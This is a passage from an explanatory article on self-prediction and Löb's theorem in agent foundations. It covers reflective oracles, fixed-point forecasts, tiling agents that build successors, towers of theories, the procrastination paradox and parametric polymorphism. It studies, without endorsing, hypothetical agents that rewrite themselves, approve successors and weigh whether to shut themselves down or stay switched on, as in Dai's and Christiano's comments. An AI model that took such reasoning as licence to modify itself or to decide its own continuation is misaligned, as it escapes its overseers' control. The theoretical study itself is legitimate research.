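Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't prevent the failure, because the controller reacts to whichever forecast comes out. Wani and colleagues note that classical computation would be enough in principle, so the failure isn't a quantum effect, and one could presumably make the same point with a lamp and a switch. The photon version adds an explicit account of the timing and the hardware. It also gives engineers a reason to care, because modern controllers for quantum computers can already read stored instructions and react to results within a run.

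The paper's remedy is a "Gödel-safe" design, in which the description of the current run may not influence any control that affects the outcome the predictor has to forecast. The system can still respond to its sensors, and it can analyse its own program for a log or for use in later runs. However, a controller that corrects errors in a quantum computer, for example, could not inspect its own queue of instructions and adjust its timing during the run, so it would have to allow for the slowest case every time. This restriction removes the guaranteed counterexample, but it does not ensure that the predictor gets the remaining cases right.

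### Forecasts that remain true once announced

An agent that reacts to forecasts of its own behaviour can still be predictable. Suppose it responds to a forecast P with the action f(P). The forecast is correct if P = f(P), which makes P a fixed point of f, but the contrary voter's f has no fixed point.

Most possible ways of responding to a forecast have a fixed point. With two actions, an agent can always choose 0, always choose 1, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite, and only the last response has no fixed point. With n actions, the proportion of responses without one is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which never exceeds about 37%. Rummens and Cuypers regard solvable cases as exceptional, but this count suggests otherwise. It gives no reason to treat the contrary voter as typical, though it doesn't measure how common each response is in practice.

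Forecasts in the form of probabilities leave even more room. Imagine that the red-ball program posts a number p on a screen, its forecast of the probability that it will pull a crate off the shelf at noon. When p is high, visitors gather under the shelf to watch, which makes the program less likely to pull. Suppose the actual probability comes out as

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

If the program posts 0.9, it will pull with probability 0.36. If it corrects the forecast to 0.36, fewer visitors come and the probability rises to 0.684. The forecast that remains true after posting satisfies p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so p = 0.5625. The program could also approach this number by repeated correction. Each round multiplies the error by −0.6, so the forecasts run 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.490, 0.606 and so on, alternating above and below 0.5625 as they get closer to it.

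A fixed point exists whenever f is continuous and both p and f(p) lie between 0 and 1. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line. A program that always pulls when p is below 0.5 and never pulls otherwise has no fixed point, because its graph jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5 without meeting the line.

Fixed points have drawbacks. A forecast of 0.5625 is accurate but of little help in deciding whether to stand under the shelf. If there are several fixed points, the forecast also helps determine what happens. For example, an agent that always does what it predicts will be right whatever it predicts, but it can't use its prediction to learn which action is better.

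### Randomised choice and reflective oracles

Sometimes an agent wants to be unpredictable, as in Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider two players who are deterministic programs and can read each other's code. If each could predict the other, no outcome would be consistent, because the player about to lose would switch. If each tries to simulate the other, neither simulation ends.

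Game theory's usual answer is for both players to choose each option with probability 0.5. Neither can then predict the other's choice, but both can know the probabilities. The difficulty is explaining how a program could work out these probabilities when the other player is an ordinary part of its environment and is also reasoning about it.

Fallenstein and colleagues do this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether a program M, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle, written O(M, p), follows these rules:

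- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O(M, p) = 1
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O(M, p) = 0
- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

The last rule covers programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let M be the program that calls O(M, 0.5) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were more than 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which would make q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, also a contradiction. So 1 − q is exactly 0.5, and the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability.

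Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies the rules for all such questions at once. This is consistent with the diagonal argument because the oracle doesn't forecast individual runs. It uses separate coin tosses to answer M's question and an outsider's identical question, so the outsider can get a different answer from the one M reacted to. They also showed that agents who use the oracle to maximise expected utility will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, that equilibrium is the 0.5 solution.

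No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle for every question. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell in general when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) takes this as a sign that such oracles are "at least distantly plausible" as models of real reasoning. The paper also notes that all the players have to use the same oracle, an assumption that is hard to justify.

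### Learning to predict oneself

People mostly predict themselves from experience. Someone who has gone running on three of the last thirty mornings can predict fairly well whether she will run tomorrow without simulating her brain. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe do an idealised version of this, treating their own past actions as evidence about what sort of agent they are.

The condition for their success, that the true universe is among their hypotheses, is called a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because of the problem raised by the contrary program. A universe that contains the agent also contains the agent's predictor. If the predictor considers every ordinary program, no ordinary program can reproduce it, so the true universe is missing from its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues include the true universe by letting the hypotheses use a reflective oracle. Their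 result shows that accurate self-prediction is a coherent ideal, but physical agents have to settle for approximations. Logical induction is one model of such approximations.

An agent can also learn about others by predicting itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, its own choice is strong evidence of what the copy will choose. An agent that left itself out of its model of the world would miss this connection. The agents in this theory take it into account, so they can cooperate even though defection is the rational choice in standard game theory.

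### A known utility function and unknown choices

In the model that Fallenstein and colleagues use, an agent's utility function is a finite lookup table that gives the utility of each outcome. The agent can read this table without predicting its own behaviour. It needs the oracle only to work out the expected utility of an action, because the result may depend on what other agents do, and they may in turn be reasoning about the agent. The same problem arises when the result depends on the agent's own later choices.

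The red-ball program can read in line 1 that 16 red balls have a utility of 16. Suppose it has 4 red balls and must decide this morning whether to keep the crate on the shelf or trade it for one more red ball, which would give it 5. Pulling the crate at noon has an expected utility of 5.5, and never pulling it has a utility of 4. If the program will pull the crate with probability p, keeping it has an expected utility of 4 + 1.5p.

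With the correct forecast of 0.5625, keeping the crate is worth about 4.84, so the program should trade. If it wrongly forecasts 0.9 and posts that on the screen, it will value the crate at 5.35 and keep it. The visitors will then crowd under the shelf, and the program will pull with a probability of only 0.36 and get an average of 4.54 red balls. Its only mistake is its forecast of what it will do at noon, since it reads its utility function correctly throughout.

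## Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

The red-ball program made a bad choice about its crate because it relied on a wrong forecast of its own behaviour. A cautious programmer might rule out such forecasts and let the arm move only after the program has proved, from PA and a description of the room, that the move will meet its goal. If the axioms and the description are true, the program will never act on a false conclusion. But some plans depend on proofs that nobody has found yet, such as proofs that a successor will find next week.

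### The theorem and its proof

Gödel's first theorem uses a sentence that is equivalent to "PA does not prove this sentence". The logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that is equivalent to "PA proves this sentence". It isn't obvious whether PA proves H, because H is true if PA proves it and false otherwise, and neither case involves a contradiction.

Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 with a general theorem:

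If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

H is equivalent to □H, so PA proves □H → H. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves H.

The proof needs three facts about provability in PA, which hold for all statements P and Q:

- *Checking*: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- *Combining*: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). In words, if "P implies Q" and P are both provable, then so is Q.
- *Internal checking*: PA proves □P → □□P. In words, if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable.

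The proof also needs a sentence L equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then P". L can refer to itself because, as in a quine, one piece of text serves as both instructions and data.

Suppose PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → P). L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
2. □(L → (□L → P)). It is provable that L implies "if L is provable, then P". This follows from line 1 by checking.
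3. □L → □(□L → P). If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P". This follows from line 2 by combining.
4. □L → (□□L → □P). If L is provable, and it is provable that L is provable, then P is provable. This follows from line 3 by combining.
5. □L → □□L. If L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. This is internal checking.
6. □L → □P. If L is provable, then P is provable. This follows from lines 4 and 5.
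7. □L → P. If L is provable, then P. This follows from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. L. Line 7 is the statement that L is equivalent to, so L follows.
9. □L. L is provable. This follows from line 8 by checking.
10. P. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any P. The assumption enters only at line 7, where it turns "P is provable" into "P".

### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

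Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is a contradiction, ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ means "if a contradiction is provable, then a contradiction is true". No contradiction is true, so this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this statement, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

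Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and let T be PA with ¬P added as an axiom. Then T proves ¬□P, meaning that PA does not prove P. But PA fails to prove P exactly when T is consistent, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves P.

Löb's theorem goes further than the consistency statement because it also applies when P is true. For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about patterns in large finite sets, is true, but PA can't prove it. PA therefore also can't prove the true statement "if PA proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then that theorem is true".

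### Each proof, but not proofs in general

For any statement P and any number n, PA can prove "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n does code a proof of P, PA can follow that proof to P. If it doesn't, PA can prove that it doesn't, and the conditional holds because its "if" part is false. So a reasoner that uses PA can accept every proof it is shown. But PA can prove the general statement □P → P, which covers all n at once, only when it can already prove P.

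Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives several examples of what this would mean for a machine that may act only once it has established some statement A. In one, the machine builds an assistant that proves theorems from the same axioms and sends an alert when it has proved A. The machine can conclude from the alert that A is provable, but it can't infer A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

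The machine can have the same problem with its own proofs. A short argument may show that a proof of A exists even when that proof is too long for any computer to write out.

Weaver points out that a simple change to the machine's rules would deal with both cases by letting □A permit any action that A would permit. But suppose the machine proves "A or □A". A is true if the first half holds and should be true if the second does, yet the machine still can't act, because it has proved neither half separately.

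The rule also fails for some statements about all numbers. For each number n, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". PA proves that every one of these statements is provable:

- If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a mechanical check will confirm this, so A(n) is provable.
- If n does code such a proof, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).

If PA could go from "A(n) is provable for every n" to "A(n) holds for every n", it would prove its own consistency. Weaver notes that the same argument applies to every consistent system that includes PA and has a mechanical list of axioms.

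*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a similar gap in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent, and it can prove that it has such a proof for every finite set. But ZFC can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, even though any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. The paper concludes that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

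### A parent, an offspring and two registers

In a 2013 draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. They were looking for designs that tile. A property tiles if an agent that has it has no motive to remove it from itself or its successors, so the property repeats across generations like floor tiles. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, treats tiling as a strict test of rationality, since a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent.

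In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic model, an agent acts only when it has proved that the action will either achieve its goal or change nothing important. For example, a parent agent of this kind might control two registers that can each hold a number. It earns $20 if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, earns nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and loses $1,000 if it writes any other pair. The parent could prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, write 2 and 6, and collect the $20.

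Suppose the parent instead considers building an offspring to do the job. The offspring reasons from the same axioms and writes a pair of numbers only after proving that they have the right sum and product. The parent must approve the offspring without working out which numbers it will write. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle.

Write G(x, y) for "x + y = 8 and x × y = 12". The parent would like to reason as follows:

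1. If the offspring writes x and y, then □G(x, y). The parent can prove this by reading the offspring's code.
2. If □G(x, y), then G(x, y).
3. Therefore, if the offspring writes x and y, then G(x, y), and the agents earn $20.

Step 2 is a soundness principle for the parent's own axioms, and the parent can't prove it. The numbers 3 and 5 show why. The parent can prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, so G(3, 5) is false, and for these numbers step 2 amounts to "PA does not prove G(3, 5)". PA would prove G(3, 5) only if it were inconsistent, so this statement is equivalent to saying that PA is consistent, which the parent can't prove. The parent therefore can't rule out that the offspring will "prove" that 3 × 5 = 12, write 3 and 5, and lose $1,000.

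The Löbian obstacle is that the parent would write 2 and 6 based on its own proof, but can't approve an offspring that would do the same based on an identical proof.

The problem would barely affect an agent that weighed probabilities. If the offspring writes a correct pair with probability p and a wrong pair otherwise, building it has an expected value of 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This is positive whenever p is above about 98%, and most people are far more confident than that in the consistency of arithmetic.

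For a goal this simple, the parent could instead have the offspring add and multiply the numbers just before writing them, and write them only if the sum is 8 and the product is 12. PA can prove that an adding routine adds correctly, so the parent wouldn't have to trust the offspring's proofs. This doesn't help when the result can't be tested quickly. If the offspring had to find a safe order for opening the twenty crates, it might rely on a long proof that the shelf would hold throughout, and testing that directly could put the shelf at risk.

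The obstacle also arises for a single agent. Suppose the parent has to decide tonight whether to stay switched on until morning, when it will fill the registers itself. Staying on is safe only if tomorrow's proofs are sound. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's 2013 post announcing the paper, Wei Dai argued that an AI that acts only on proofs could not choose to stay on rather than shut itself down at once, because it can't prove that it won't later do something worse than nothing. He concluded that the trouble comes from acting only on proofs and has little to do with self-modification. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the research, gave the example of an agent offered $10 to kill itself. In the register example, the parent would take the $10, because it can't prove that staying on to earn $20 is safe.

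### A tower of theories

A parent can trust its offspring if the parent's axioms are stronger than the offspring's. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA plus the axiom "if PA proves P, then P" for every statement P. (P may contain a variable, so one axiom can cover every number n.) These axioms are about proofs in PA, not proofs in T₁, so Löb's theorem doesn't make T₁ inconsistent. A parent that reasons from T₁ can carry out step 2 for an offspring that reasons from PA.

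But the parent still can't trust an offspring that uses T₁. For that it would need T₂, which adds "if T₁ proves P, then P" for every P, and so on. An agent that starts with T₃ can build one that uses T₂, which can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses PA. The PA agent can't approve any further offspring that acts on proofs from PA. Each generation uses a weaker theory than its parent. Researchers have compared this to telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten as cells divide.

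The weaker agents can't prove some theorems that the stronger ones can. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, and it can prove that it has such a proof for every height, but it can't prove that the player beats every hydra. T₁ can prove this. So if the robot arm could earn a reward only by proving this result, an agent with T₁ could earn it, but its offspring with PA could not.

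Adding levels to the tower allows more generations of agents, but the sequence still has to end. If the first agent uses a theory that contains every finite level T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, it can trust an offspring at any of those levels, but it has to pick one. If it picks T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, a million more generations can follow that offspring. Further levels can be built above all the finite ones and numbered with ordinals. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agents still run out of levels, just as the descending line of machines in Alexander's result has to end.

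Two theories can't avoid this limit by proving each other's consistency. Suppose theory S proves that theory T is consistent, and T proves that S is consistent. S can then prove that if S were inconsistent, T would be too, because T could verify the proof of a contradiction in S and so prove both that S is inconsistent and that it is consistent. Since S also proves that T is consistent, it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is therefore inconsistent.

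A parent's axioms needn't be stronger than its offspring's in every respect, though. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in a system that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA, since each can prove some things that the other can't. An offspring could therefore prove some arithmetic statements that its parent can't.

The finite limit may matter little in practice, since the first agent could choose a level so high that the universe would end before its descendants used it up. The tower's more basic flaw is that the parent's axioms let it trust the lower levels but leave out the general reason for trusting any of them. Anyone who believes that PA is sound has much the same reason to believe that every finite level is sound, and an agent at level 99 reasons no less carefully than one at level 100. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the line of agents never ends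 and their strength never falls below a fixed minimum, though Weaver remarks that both have "a nonstandard flavor".

### Why anyone would ask for proof

An agent that settles for 98% confidence would build the offspring, but in the announcement Yudkowsky gives a reason to demand proof. If each self-modification carries its own independent risk of disaster, a long series is almost bound to fail. With a risk of 0.1% each time, an agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 modifications and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Proofs don't carry a separate risk at each step, because if the axioms are true, every correct proof has a true conclusion. If the axioms are false, the danger comes from that one shared mistake.

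Yudkowsky limits this argument to certain modifications at certain stages of development. His main case is an agent rewriting code on a computer chip, where the same input reliably gives the same output. In that case, testing average performance could miss a rare but catastrophic error in the part of the code that represents the agent's goals.

Bill Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent can't prove anything about its environment without assuming how likely different environments are and how reliable its own memory is. In his view, its proofs about the world are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations, and it can do without such assumptions only in pure mathematics. Hibbard is right about a physical object such as a shelf, since a proof about it is no better than the measurements that went into it. His objection is weaker for code running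 on a chip. A proof about code also assumes that the hardware works, but chips fail rarely enough for the proof to remove most of the risk. Proof is therefore most useful when an agent edits its own program, which is also when the Löbian obstacle arises.

### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim

Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The paper uses first-order logic, the logic in which logicians usually state PA, because it has well-developed tools for reasoning about proofs. He added that this logic fits most real environments poorly.

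In the comments, he described the paper's aim as finding one precise difficulty with standard methods and using it to make progress on the vaguer question of how an agent can keep its goals through many self-modifications. He and Herreshoff were not arguing that the Löbian obstacle would stop anyone from building AI, or that their formalism would suit a real AI. He also wrote that anyone able to build a "Friendly AI", meaning one whose goals are reliably good for people, would by default not have been troubled by the problem.

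Yudkowsky defended this with an analogy to chess. A procedure that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from a practical program like Deep Blue, but someone who can't describe even that procedure is confused about chess and won't get far with a real program. He admitted that he couldn't be certain the analogy holds. It depends on whether self-modifying agents will resemble the model at all, which another commenter, Jonah Sinick, thought very unlikely. Sinick argued that there were so many possible AI designs that safety research on any one of them would probably turn out to be irrelevant.

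The paper left large problems open. It extended its results only very crudely to agents that maximise expected utility, and it gave no basic rule for how such agents should decide whether to modify themselves.

### The objection that people manage anyway

People plan for next year, train their successors and change their own habits of thought, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to stop them. If a computer could in principle do everything a brain does, then some computable reasoners cope with the problem. Nick Beckstead argued along these lines in the comments on the announcement, saying that because evolution produced people who can deal with whatever difficulty the theorem poses, the ordinary development of AI would probably produce machines that can too, even without a special effort.

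The theorem applies to systems that satisfy checking, combining and internal checking, not to every computable system. People satisfy none of these reliably. They fail to draw conclusions from things they believe, and they don't always know what they believe. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) builds a logic for agents more like people. These agents know only true things and don't believe contradictions, but they don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived for either their knowledge or their beliefs.

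People's trust in themselves is also weaker than the kind the theorem rules out. A careful accountant thinks nearly all her calculations are right, but she expects to find a mistake now and then. A perfectly logical reasoner who satisfied the three conditions and believed that every conclusion it would ever reach was true would have to believe everything, including falsehoods such as 3 × 5 = 12.

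Mathematicians believe that PA is sound, usually because its axioms seem true and its rules preserve truth. This reasoning uses a notion of truth that PA can't express. It doesn't give mathematicians an ability that machines lack, since a program can adopt the axioms of T₁ just as easily. Neither mathematicians nor programs have a single set of axioms that is consistent, includes PA and proves its own soundness.

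Christiano replied to Beckstead that someone could have raised a similar objection to mathematical logic. People reasoned well for thousands of years without formal systems, but this was no reason not to study them. Beckstead rejected the comparison because he had claimed only that machines would overcome the obstacle somehow, which is compatible with formal logic being useful. Christiano agreed that nobody expected a disaster from an AI that was unable to overcome the obstacle. He worried that people might build powerful AI without a good theory of how it reasons about itself, and so without a sound basis for predicting its behaviour.

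Beckstead's objection is a good reason to doubt that the Löbian obstacle will stop AI development, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff never said it would. The objection doesn't explain how human self-trust works or whether it would be good enough for an agent that rewrites itself thousands of times, and people have never had to test theirs that way.

Beckstead also suspected that the theorem matters only when an agent compares basic standards for what to believe, not when it considers a better arm, a faster computer or a more efficient search method. Whether this is right depends on what the agent has to prove. A parent can show, without any trust in its axioms, that a faster copy of itself will write the same numbers sooner. But to prove that the copy will earn $20 or at least lose nothing, it needs the missing soundness principle, however small the change. It would need the same principle to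 justify leaving itself unchanged.

Giving up the demand for proof removes this particular difficulty. Christiano wrote in 2013 that probabilities soften the impossibility results, but he warned that nobody had yet shown that a probabilistic agent could trust itself in the way one would want. Much of the later work has been on probabilistic agents. In a 2024 discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because results about probabilistic agents seemed likely to be strong enough and to need "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

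## Ways around Löb's theorem within logic

Attempts to overcome the Löbian obstacle that still require proof mostly change either the axioms an agent reasons from or the conclusions it may act on.

### Checking each change separately

The simplest proposal is that a parent doesn't need to trust its offspring's proofs, because it can check each proposed change itself. For example, the red-ball program can prove, without assuming that PA is sound, that a faster sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one.

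The method also works for some changes to the decision rule. The program could divide the states of the room into a few regions, such as "crate on the shelf", "crate in the gripper" and "shelf collapsed", and then draw an arrow from one region to another if the new rule could lead from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of arrows runs from the present region to "shelf collapsed", the new rule is safe. Some arrows may stand for moves that never happen, so the program may reject some safe rules, but it will never accept an unsafe one.

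Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, since the program can stick to changes it can check. The usual reply concerns long chains, in which an agent approves a successor, which builds another, and so on up to, say, the millionth. The millionth agent may use design principles unknown to the original, so the original can't predict in detail what it will do. The original would like to argue that the millionth agent is safe because its builder only builds agents it has proved safe, and that the builder is safe for the same reason, all the way back. Each step of that argument goes from "the builder proved it" to "it is true", which is the inference that Löb's theorem blocks. Separate checks are therefore enough for an agent that leaves its own checker alone, but not for one that hands the checking over to its successors.

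### Agents that approve only provably safe changes

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked out what an agent of this kind would have to prove. Their agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, such as "do nothing". It also has a suggester, which may be clever but which nobody fully trusts. If the suggester proposes action a after observation o, it must attach a proof, in some theory T, that

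EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).

The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise follows the fallback policy. If everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse, in expectation, than its fallback policy would.

Now suppose the suggested action installs a successor of the same design, with a fallback policy of its own. The agent can approve this if it can prove three things:

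- The expected utility of the action is whatever the successor will achieve, with an allowance for the chance that something breaks the agent first.
- The new fallback policy would do at least as well as the old one.
- The successor will do at least as well as the new fallback policy.

The agent can often establish the first two from its knowledge of the environment. But to show that the successor will match its fallback policy, it needs to know that what the successor proves is true. If the successor also uses T, then T has to prove its own soundness. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove the absurd conclusion that every action is at least as good as the new fallback action, which would make the new fallback policy the worst one possible.

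An agent can avoid this by giving its successor a theory from one level lower in the tower of theories.

Fallenstein and Soares found a difficulty in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. To compare the two, the machine has to work out how well it would do if it carried on. If its axioms were inconsistent, its future self could prove anything, and might by luck adopt the best policy. The machine can't rule this out, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged.

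### The button that nobody presses

It may seem that the cure is a theory strong enough to let an agent approve every successor like itself. But suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each time step it can press the button, or it can wait and find itself in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. It presses unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. If it trusts its own future proofs, it can reason as follows:

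1. If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or wait again.
2. If I wait again, it will be because I have proved that the button will still get pressed.
3. Whatever I prove is true, so in that case the button will get pressed.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can wait now.

The agent waits, and at the next step it faces the same choice, goes through the same argument and waits again. In this problem, called the procrastination paradox, the agent never presses the button, even though at every step it has a proof that the button will be pressed. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Yudkowsky's write-up of the paradox among the results of a workshop held that December.

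The argument is like a proof by induction with no starting point, since at every step the agent leaves the job to a later step. If the agent knew that the button would vanish after step 100, it would press it at step 100, because it could no longer leave the job for later. So the paradox needs an agent with no known last step, which is one reason some people find it hard to take seriously. It does show that an agent can trust its own kind of reasoning so much that it never does its job. The parent with the two registers has the opposite problem, because it trusts its own kind of reasoning too little to build an offspring and collect $20.

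An agent that reasons from ordinary set theory (ZFC) can't carry out step 3, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". A good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### An endless sequence of theories

In the tower of theories, each theory proves that the one below it is sound, and the agents eventually reach the bottom. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains an endless sequence of theories, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, in which each theory proves that the next is sound. The original agent uses S₀, its successor uses S₁, and each later agent uses the next theory in the sequence.

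The obvious way to build such a sequence fails. Let each Sₙ be PA plus the axiom "if Sₙ₊₁ proves P, then P" for every statement P. These theories all have the same form, so raising every index by one turns a proof of a contradiction in S₀ into a proof of a contradiction in S₁. Since S₀ can prove this and also proves that S₁ is sound, it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by adding a guard to each axiom:

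if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then (if Sₙ₊₁ proves P, then P).

For any particular n, PA can check that n does not code such a proof, so Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is sound. But PA can't prove that the check would succeed for every n, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent. Raising the indices in a proof now requires new checks, and S₀ can't prove that all of them would succeed.

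Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, present a construction by the logician Albert Visser that uses the same guard. The argument that S₀ is consistent is short:

1. Suppose set theory is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it. The guard then fails at n, so Sₙ is just PA. Sₙ₋₁ adds the soundness of PA, Sₙ₋₂ adds the soundness of Sₙ₋₁, and so on back to S₀. This is an ordinary finite tower, and set theory can prove that such towers are consistent.
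2. So set theory proves "if set theory is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if S₀ is inconsistent, then set theory is consistent".
3. If S₀ really were inconsistent, set theory could verify the contradiction. It would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

So if set theory is consistent, S₀ is too. Each agent can approve the next without end, and none has axioms weaker than PA.

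However, these theories prove falsehoods. For example, S₀ proves that some number codes a contradiction in set theory. The construction also brings back the paradox. Suppose that agent n reasons from Sₙ and presses the button unless it has proved that a later agent will. It can prove that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof in Sₙ₊₁ that a later agent will do so. It can also prove that Sₙ₊₁ is sound. Agent n therefore concludes that a later agent will press the button, and waits. The same is true for every n, so no agent presses it. *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems in this area, calls the construction "Marcello's Waterfall" and attributes the procrastination to the construction's self-trust.

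Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a repair worked out with Christiano. Each theory keeps the guard but adds only that the next theory is *consistent*. If set theory is consistent, everything these theories prove is true.

Consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". Suppose the next theory proved that the shelf will never collapse, but the shelf did collapse. If the room follows computable laws, PA could verify the collapse by calculation. The next theory includes PA, so it would contradict itself. An agent that knows the next theory is consistent can therefore rely on its successor to keep the shelf up. "The button will be pressed at some time" is not a statement of this kind, so a successor's proof of it doesn't justify waiting.

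Fallenstein and Soares extended the repair to agents that maximise utility over time. Suppose the utility at each time step t lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight γₜ, and the weights add up to a finite total. An agent then prefers plan a to plan b, or is indifferent, when, for all T and T′,

Σ γₜ EU(a, t) for t up to T + Σ γₜ for t after T ≥ Σ γₜ EU(b, t) for t up to T′.

The left side gives plan a the best possible utility after time T, and the right side gives plan b nothing after T′. If plan a were worse, the comparison would fail at some finite T and T′. It therefore has the form "no counterexample is ever found", and successors can pass it on forever. Such an agent must care when the button is pressed, because a reward far in the future counts for almost nothing.

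Łełyk and Walsh report that a program can list an endless sequence of theories that are right whenever they prove that something checkable will eventually happen. Each theory also proves that the next one is right in this way. If an agent using one of these theories proves that a later agent will press the button, then a later agent really will. But Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov proved that no program can list such a sequence for claims like "there is a time after which the shelf never collapses". What the agents can know about their own line is also limited, because no program can list a sequence of consistent theories for which PA proves, as a general statement, that each theory proves the next one consistent.

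### Trust that loses one step

The 2013 paper's other main construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory is PA with an extra symbol, κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms never specify. For every statement P(κ), it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and this theory proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1).

If an agent learns that its theory proves "the shelf will stay up for κ steps", it can conclude only that the shelf will stay up for κ − 1 steps. This is weak enough to avoid a contradiction. When κ is 0, all the new axioms are trivially true. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, which makes the axioms true when κ is n + 1. By induction, they are true for every κ.

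The lost step doesn't matter, because the successor takes over one step later. Suppose a parent has to show that the shelf will stay up for κ steps from now. Its successor will act only on proofs that the shelf will stay up for κ steps from when it takes over. The parent can conclude that the shelf will stay up for κ − 1 steps from then, which is κ steps from now. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

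*Vingean Reflection* lists this among the constructions that avoid the procrastination paradox. An agent whose goal is to have the button pressed within κ steps can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case the button has to be pressed immediately, so the agent presses it.

It is less clear what κ would mean to an agent with beliefs about a real room. The arm can't work out whether a repair to the shelf would last κ steps if it doesn't know whether κ is 10 or 10 billion. In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar did build a later version, model polymorphism, into HOL, a system for writing and checking proofs. MIRI reported, in a response to reviewers published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that the follow-up project was progressing slowly because parts of HOL were unpolished.

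### Acting on what is assertible

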